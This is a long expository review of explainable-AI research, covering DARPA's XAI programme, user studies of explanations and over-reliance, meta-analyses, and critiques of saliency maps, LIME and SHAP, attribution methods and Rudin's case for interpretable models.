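Gunning and Aha group the techniques DARPA had in mind under three strategies. *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a part that generates explanations. The team at Raytheon BBN, for instance, matched individual neurons to concepts, so their system could report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. *Interpretable models* have a readable structure from the start, like the rule lists of Letham and colleagues. *Model induction* means experimenting on a finished model to infer a simpler, approximate one, as LIME does. Charles River Analytics systematically included and removed concepts, such as parts of a scene, and built a causal model of their effect on the system's output.

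Of the eleven teams that developed such systems, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. In data analytics, the user is an analyst who decides which of the software's recommendations to pursue, and in autonomy, the user is an operator who decides which missions to delegate to a machine. Each team chose its own test problem for the first evaluations, in the autumn of 2018, so the teams' results are hard to compare.

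A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

### What counts as a successful explanation

The psychology team described explanation as a chain. A good explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning the user's own idea of how the system works. A better mental model improves the user's performance, and both help the user to trust the system when it deserves it. Since any link can fail, the evaluators had to measure each one separately:

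| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How clear and useful users say the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether users do their job better |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to |

The evaluation plan had four test conditions. In three, users worked with the new system and received full explanations, partial explanations or none. In the fourth, the control condition, they worked with a leading system that could not explain itself. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of explaining, and the partial explanations helped to show which features of an explanation mattered. The control condition was meant to reveal whether developers had made the new system less accurate in order to make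 it explainable.

In their 2017 paper *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a more general scheme with three levels of evaluation, which differ in realism and cost. For a loan model, an *application-grounded* test would have loan officers use the explanations in their normal work. A *human-grounded* test would give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. A *functionally grounded* test involves no people and measures a stand-in for clarity, such as the number of rules in a list. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such stand-ins made most sense once experiments with people had shown that they track something useful.

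### Miller's case from the social sciences

Neither scheme specifies what a good explanation contains. Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, looked for an answer in how people explain things to each other. His review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, first appeared in 2017 and covered more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

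Miller's main finding was that explanations are *contrastive*. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had expected. In his example, a program labels a picture of a small creature as a spider, and a user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The answer is that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. Features that spiders and beetles share may also have influenced the program, but citing them would not help this user.

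This suggests that the reference for SHAP should match the comparison the user has in mind. If a refused applicant is thinking of a colleague on the same salary who got a loan, SHAP should compare the applicant with that colleague rather than with the average applicant.

Miller also found that people select one or two causes from a long list, often the unusual ones, and that explanation is social. The explainer considers what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask further questions. MYCIN's developers had encountered the same requirement decades earlier, when their program could not keep track of a dialogue. Miller added that citing causes usually works better than citing probabilities.

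His evidence is about what people offer and accept as explanations in ordinary life. It is a good guide to what users will find natural, but an explanation that feels natural can still lead someone to a bad decision.

### Oregon State's comparison

Oregon State University had one of the three teams that worked only on autonomy. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the team's series of experiments, which aimed to help users decide when they would want an AI to act on their behalf.

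The team built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and repeatedly chooses which quadrant to attack, trying to maximise its score. The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they bring. The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group got no explanations. A second got saliency maps, which showed the parts of the game map the agent was focusing on. A third got bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent predicted for its possible actions. The fourth got both saliency maps and bars.

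In a two-hour session, each participant predicted 14 of the agent's decisions. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, along with any explanation. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw no explanations. Reward bars helped participants predict the agent's next decision more than saliency maps did. But success in every group varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. Dodge and colleagues therefore concluded that no type of explanation was clearly best. Both tests were supposed to measure a participant's mental model, but they produced different rankings, so a team that ran only one of them could have reached a different conclusion.

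They suspected that users could not form a coherent model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They built another agent, for a game based on *StarCraft II*, that plans by searching a tree of possible future states and displays part of that tree as its explanation. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw only the current options. The result is encouraging, but the count includes remarks that an explanation was confusing, and more remarks do not necessarily mean better understanding.

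The biggest practical gain came from changing what users did with the explanations. The team adapted the After-Action Review, a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. Users predict what should happen, watch what does happen, say why they think it happened and suggest how the agent could improve. In a later experiment, Dodge and colleagues gave all participants the same explanations but gave only some of them the review procedure. Those with the procedure found more of the agent's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms.

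### What DARPA learned

Gunning and three colleagues published a retrospective on the programme in 2021. By then about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through online platforms. Users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough to warrant them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also cancel out its benefit.

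The retrospective also reported that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. If that held generally, it would be the best argument for explanations, because a user who can spot the AI's mistakes is worth keeping in the process. But two sets of controlled experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, found that explaining an AI's outputs or showing its workings can make its mistakes harder to catch.

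### Pricing apartments with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments. Four groups also saw a model's predictions, which were the same across groups for nearly all the apartments. These groups differed only in how the model was presented: it used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. People shown the coefficients of the two-feature model could see that each bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction and each square foot $1,000. A fifth group worked without a model.

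In the first experiment, 1,250 online participants practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve new ones. Those given a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

As expected, people who saw the simple model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because people's own estimates of ordinary apartments were on average less accurate than the model's.

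The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers had invented the stranger one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, an obvious mistake to anyone who noticed the bathroom coefficient and thought about it. Yet people who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who could not ($p = 0.003$). A second experiment with 750 people, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

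The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a more direct measure of how far the model's advice changed someone's mind:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction $m$, and $u_2$ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Participants gave about the same weight to the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Calling the hidden model a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

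In this experiment, seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. The coefficients might distract people from the apartment itself, and making an initial estimate without them might have prevented that. Alternatively, people in the earlier experiments might have anchored on their guesses of what the model would predict. Those guesses were higher, and closer to the model's mistaken prediction, when people could see how the model worked.

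The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step, so there was no anchor. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the mistakes less, which suggests that the coefficients distracted them. Participants who got a short warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the predictions more, and seeing the coefficients no longer significantly reduced their corrections.

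All four experiments used one type of model, one kind of task and lay participants, so they do not show that visible models are useless. The researchers themselves benefited from a visible model when they chose the unusual apartments, because they could see from its coefficients that it would overvalue bathrooms. A developer who has time to look for faults in a model may benefit much more from seeing inside it than someone with a dozen apartments to price.

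### When explanations persuade people to accept mistakes

Earlier experiments had often found that people with an AI that explained its advice did better than people working alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in every study they listed, the AI alone would have done better still. On a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, for instance, people were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. In such a setting, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their accuracy, whether or not it helps them understand anything.

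A fairer test needs an AI that is about as good as the people it advises. Bansal and colleagues chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, of which the AI correctly judged 84% as positive or negative. In pilot tests, people working without the AI had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The study also used 20 questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, and after screening each condition had about 100. For the reviews, workers earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

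Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that LIME selected as having most influenced the AI. One version also highlighted the words that favoured the other answer, and another did so only when the AI's confidence was low. One of the researchers also wrote or selected some explanations by hand to test whether poor explanations were holding people back.

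In the main study, people working alone scored 82% on the beer reviews. They scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation of that answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation led to significantly higher scores than showing just the AI's confidence.

The overall scores hide two opposite effects. If $p$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

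$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where $a$ is how often the person gives the right answer when the AI is right, and $b$ is how often the person does so when the AI is wrong. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise $a$ and lower $b$. With $p = 0.84$, a rise of one percentage point in $a$ makes up for a fall of just over five points in $b$. An explanation can therefore leave accuracy unchanged while making people noticeably worse at catching mistakes. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same rise would hide a fall of 19 points. In a hospital, where a missed mistake might cost far more than an unnecessary second look, average accuracy would be a poor way to judge such a tool.

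Researchers call this tendency to accept wrong advice *over-reliance*. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy for people to see, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

The law school result needs some caution because the AI could not generate usable explanations for those questions. Instead, a researcher condensed explanations from a test preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option. When the AI was wrong, participants saw a competent human argument for the wrong answer, so it is not surprising that some of them believed it. Over-reliance also increased on the beer reviews, where LIME produced the highlights, so this objection does not apply there.

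Participants' opinions of the AI's help did not reliably reflect their performance. On the law school questions, 63% of those who saw a researcher's explanations adapted to the AI's confidence called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call tests with simplified tasks like these human-grounded, and professionals might behave differently. But in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report that explanations also did not help with two more practical applications, detecting fraud and matching papers to peer reviewers. They blame methods optimised for narrow technical goals that have little connection to their claimed uses.

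### Pooling the experiments

Haag's meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which each decision is either right or wrong. Meta-analyses like this one express results as standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

People who got AI advice with explanations outperformed people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice did better than about 70% of those without help. The advantage over people who got AI advice without explanations was only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On the same assumption, the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of those who got advice alone, where 50% would mean no effect.

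Even this figure may overstate the effect. In studies with a low risk of bias, the difference was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns, such as missing details about how the researchers assigned people to groups, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

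The type of explanation made no clear difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but they are too uncertain to rank. The studies measured whether explanations help a person make a correct decision with the AI's advice. Loan applicants want to contest a decision or get a different one next time, so the result for counterfactual explanations is not a reason to stop giving them to applicants.

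Haag's analysis leaves out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it does not cover what people might learn from explanations for later tasks. It also treats advice with and without a confidence score as the same baseline. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because a confidence score alone may provide much of the help people hope to get from an explanation.

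In *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, and they plan to keep updating the results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI, with a shortfall of 0.23. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) notes that the losses in the 2024 analysis came mainly from decision tasks, which are also the focus of most research on explanations.

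Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where it provided an explanation ($p = 0.002$). But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. The baseline is people without any AI, so the gain combines the value of the explanation with the value of the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Haag's figure of 0.09 is better evidence of what explanations add because it comes from directly comparing advice with and without them, though mostly for older systems.

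It remains difficult for a person and an AI working together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a November 2026 study of parole decisions, calls this goal "elusive". The study also found that fairness explanations made decisions fairer, a benefit that an analysis of accuracy would miss.

### How many papers test explanations on people

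These analyses draw on a small part of the field. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those and found that 128 had carried one out, or 0.7% of the total.

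The true share is probably a good deal higher. The search required a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list. The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper mentions "user studies" but contains none of the required phrases, so the search would probably have counted the paper as having no human evaluation, although it had 1,626 participants. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had tested explanations with users, nearly thirty times their own figure.

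Many of the tests Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable. A "yes" to that question is poor evidence that an explanation will help anyone make a decision, because participants in Bansal and colleagues' study liked some explanations that had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

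## Disputes over whether explanations are true to the model, 2016 to 2026

The experiments with users measured whether explanations helped people, but mostly did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model. People can find an explanation clear and convincing even if it has little to do with how the model produced its output. From 2016 onwards, a series of papers argued that the field's most popular methods often produced such explanations.

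### Lipton's complaint

Researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word, as Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Some wanted people to trust a model. Others wanted clues about causes, assurance that a model would work in new conditions, useful information for a decision maker, or a way to check for discrimination. An explanation that serves one of these aims may not serve another.

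One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. An explanation that cited asthma as a reason for low risk would be faithful to the model. A hospital could learn from it not to use the model to decide who needs urgent care, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a fact about asthma.

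Lipton also denied that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Apart from the problem of size, linear models have weights that can change with the choice of features. For instance, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, since people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

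Lipton warned that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise post-hoc explanations to be plausible. In one project he cited, researchers trained one model to play a game and another to describe its strategy in the words of human players, but nothing ensured that the descriptions were true. He compared this to university admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" can disguise racial discrimination. Lipton was arguing about what could go wrong and did not test any of the popular methods.

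### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. If they do, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network could only memorise the labels, so it got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. They ran the first test on a large ImageNet classifier, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

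Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, failed. It discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive outlines. These outlines hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sudden changes in brightness without a trained model. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted will naturally assume that the network recognised the bird.

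With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input (minus the baseline), which preserves the input's shape regardless of the gradients.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied the same year that the signs of the attributions carry meaning, and that the method passes the test if the comparison keeps them. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures support this. The test does show, however, that people should not view these maps without the signs, as many do.

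Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed an espresso next to a baboon and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation then highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for networks without that training. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this version of the test, as do plain gradients. The evidence is mostly example images, but it is enough to show that whether a method passes can depend on the task.

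Binder, Weber and colleagues made a more damaging critique in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Adebayo and colleagues' test gives maps better scores the more they change, which favours noisy maps. Binder and colleagues proved that when the test uses SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, maps of unrelated random dots score close to the best possible. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps explain why they do well on the test.

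Replacing the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and those parts tend to dominate whatever comes after. Take a single neuron with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as active as the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most

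$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

Some networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of a layer's input past that layer. Randomising one layer of such a network barely changed the network's output, so a faithful explanation should barely change either.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method marked as most important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods, roughly the reverse of the randomisation results. Some of the researchers had helped to invent relevance propagation and so had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise does not depend on that. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check, never to rank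 the methods that pass.

Researchers still ran the randomisation test in 2026, and the result could depend on how they measured similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation of the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which suggests no change, but SSIM fell to around 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a network with a built-in explanation. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but they shared only 10.9% of their most important patches, where chance would give 10%.

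### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP alter an input and record how the output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered inputs often don't resemble real ones. LIME adds random noise to each value, so an altered input may describe a defendant with 2.4 previous convictions. A dishonest developer could detect such inputs and answer them differently.

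Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish real inputs from altered ones, and used it to switch between two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On ProPublica's data about defendants in Florida, the biased model $f$ predicted high risk for every black defendant and low risk for everyone else. The innocent model $\psi$ ignored race and used one or two made-up features unrelated to race. $f$ made the decisions about real defendants, while LIME and SHAP mostly tested $\psi$. Slack and colleagues repeated the experiment with data on crime in American communities, and with German loan applications, where $f$ decided by gender.

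| Share of test cases in which the attack displaced race or gender as the top feature | LIME, one innocent feature | SHAP, one innocent feature | SHAP, two innocent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | not tested |

SHAP was harder to manipulate, partly because its contributions have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. In the attack on SHAP, the combined model also made the same decisions as $f$ for only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% in the attack on LIME.

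The developer has to know which method an inspector will use, since models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. A much simpler defence is to count the model's real decisions by race, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. This would have exposed the model for defendants immediately, because it treated every black person one way and everyone else another. The attack is a strong reason not to rely on LIME or SHAP to inspect a company that has something to hide. It is less of a worry for developers explaining their own models, although their explanations also depend on how the model treats inputs that nobody will ever submit. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* proposed one for both methods.

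### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American companies, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction, but did not expect the numerical scores to match.

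Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations' top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement, a stricter version, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The study compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs.

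For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The share of top-five features that two methods had in common suggests more agreement, but it cannot fall below 0.6 because there are only seven features. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches of the image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

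In a separate online study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When they saw a disagreement, they often chose a method for its theory or its publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about daily work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That was 12 of 14 people, seven with rules of thumb and five with no method. The other two used a measure of faithfulness. The result is suggestive, but the sample is too small to represent the profession.

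Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation. But methods that compute different things, as in the loan example, would disagree even if each worked perfectly. Across the COMPAS models, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected because the first pair measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 2 and years in a job a weight of 5, and an applicant has an income value of 10 and one year in the job. Years in the job has the larger gradient (5 against 2), but income has the larger contribution (20 against 5). A data scientist therefore needs to decide which of the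 two to measure before picking a method.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective. This could spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both give misleading explanations.

### What an attribution cannot tell the user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for methods like SHAP and integrated gradients, people cannot in general infer, as they often do, that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output, or that a feature with zero attribution does not matter.

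Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, as integrated gradients is, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

A case with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a lender scores people only by income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant has 1. Consider two possible models:

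$$f(z) = z, \qquad g(z) = \begin{cases} 3z & \text{if } z \le 0.5 \\ 2 - z & \text{if } z > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both functions give the baseline a score of 0 and the applicant a score of 1, so any complete method must assign income an attribution of 1 in both. But a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score under $f$ and lower it under $g$. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up many such functions.

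The theorem applies only if the feature has a continuous range of values around the applicant's own and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to bend between that small range and the values outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they give the right answer for very small changes.

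"Impossible" here means that no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all the models that meet these conditions. A particular bank's model may be much better behaved than $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this objection and found failures on average too, in theory for a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

A study of clinical trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues made this mistake when it took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. In the earlier loan example, the approved applicant's permanent job gets a Shapley value of 0 when the baseline is someone who also has a permanent job but has a missed payment. Yet without that job, the applicant's score would fall from 70 to 20 and the lender would refuse the loan.

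They propose defining the question first, then running the model many times with the feature changed. For a lender who wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant, this is simpler and more reliable than SHAP.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had helped to develop rule lists and CORELS, thought it was wrong to rely on explanations of black-box models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using inherently interpretable models instead.

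Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong. The argument is strong against surrogate models such as LIME's, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise warns that local approximations are accurate only for a "slice" of a model. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan with a clean repayment record" leaves out most of the model, but a bank can check that it is true by running the model once.

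Rudin next argues that even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. A heat map shows where the important pixels in a photograph are, but not how the network uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight much the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Grad-CAM separates categories better, but it still shows only location.

She also argues that people can combine a readable model with other information. A judge who sees that a risk score ignores the seriousness of the current charge can weigh the seriousness separately, and a defendant can spot a typing error that affected the score. This is plausible for someone with time and a reason to look. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments showed that people don't automatically catch a readable model's mistakes, and sometimes catch fewer than they would with an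 opaque model.

Rudin's last premise is that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable. If her premises are right, developers should not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well. This conclusion is more cautious than her title because it applies only when such a model exists.

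### Is there an accuracy trade-off?

DARPA's notional chart of accuracy against explainability is the best-known statement of the opposite view, though Gunning and Aha write only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. Rudin denies only that the tension is necessary, so the two positions are closer than they look. The useful question is how often a trade-off occurs.

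Krishna and colleagues happen to provide some evidence, since they had to train four kinds of model on each table before they could explain them:

| Test accuracy | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| German loans | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, is the simplest of the four and loses almost no accuracy. The loan figures come from only 200 test applicants, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.75 is two people. In the COMPAS data, the models were predicting whether COMPAS itself would rate someone as high-risk, not whether the person would reoffend. But the CORELS rule lists, which did predict reoffending, were also about as accurate as COMPAS.

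Two small tables are too little evidence to decide the question. Lipton points out that linear models sometimes perform as well only because experts have put a lot of work into constructing their inputs, which can make those inputs hard to understand. In his own work on medical records that change over time, linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only with such inputs.

Rudin's claim is much harder to defend for photographs. Neural networks beat hand-designed features by a wide margin in the 2012 ImageNet competition, and nobody has produced a short rule list over pixels that comes close to their accuracy. Rudin's answer is to change what "interpretable" means for images. In 2019 she and colleagues introduced a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. It was at most a few percentage points less accurate than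 similar networks without this restriction. A person can follow the comparisons, but the network computes similarity with millions of learned weights, so it remains opaque by Lipton's strictest standard, that a person could work through the whole calculation.

Networks designed to be interpretable also need testing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces one such network for images and applies Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test to check that the network's maps depend on its learned weights.

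The evidence therefore favours DARPA's chart for images and Rudin's position for tables with meaningful columns, the kind of data used in most of the bail, credit and hiring models that worry her.

Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) raise a different objection in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, suggesting that an AI system may not need an explanation in ordinary language if its error rate on new cases is acceptably low. They compare such a system to a nuclear power plant, which the politicians responsible for energy cannot explain either. The comparison is weak because engineers understand how a reactor works, whereas nobody understands a large neural network in that way. But Emmert-Streib and colleagues agree with Rudin that developers should not choose an opaque model by default. They want developers to compare it with explainable alternatives first,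 considering risk and usefulness as well as errors.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Many papers don't measure whether their explanations are faithful to the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. The review lists 12 properties of a good explanation, including compactness, completeness and correctness (its term for faithfulness).

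Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing correctness with plausibility. When an explanation looks wrong, the explanation method may have failed, or it may have correctly exposed a bad model, and looking at examples cannot show which. If a heat map for the pneumonia model highlighted asthma as a sign of low risk, a doctor might reject the map even though the fault was in the model.

The most common tests therefore change the input and run the model again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the insertion curve, which starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and restores features in order of attribution, largest first. If the attributions are faithful, the output should rise quickly. A deletion curve starts from the original input and removes features in the same order, so the output should fall quickly.

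The results of these tests also depend on the baseline, meaning the values that replace deleted features. In the loan example, the approved applicant scores 70. If deleted features are set to 0, removing the permanent job first lowers the score to 20, while removing the clean record first lowers it only to 30, so the test favours an explanation that ranks the job higher. If the replacement values come from someone with a permanent job and a missed payment, "removing" the job changes nothing, and the test favours the clean record. Each version favours attributions that use the same baseline as the test, so an attribution that is correct for a different baseline can score poorly.

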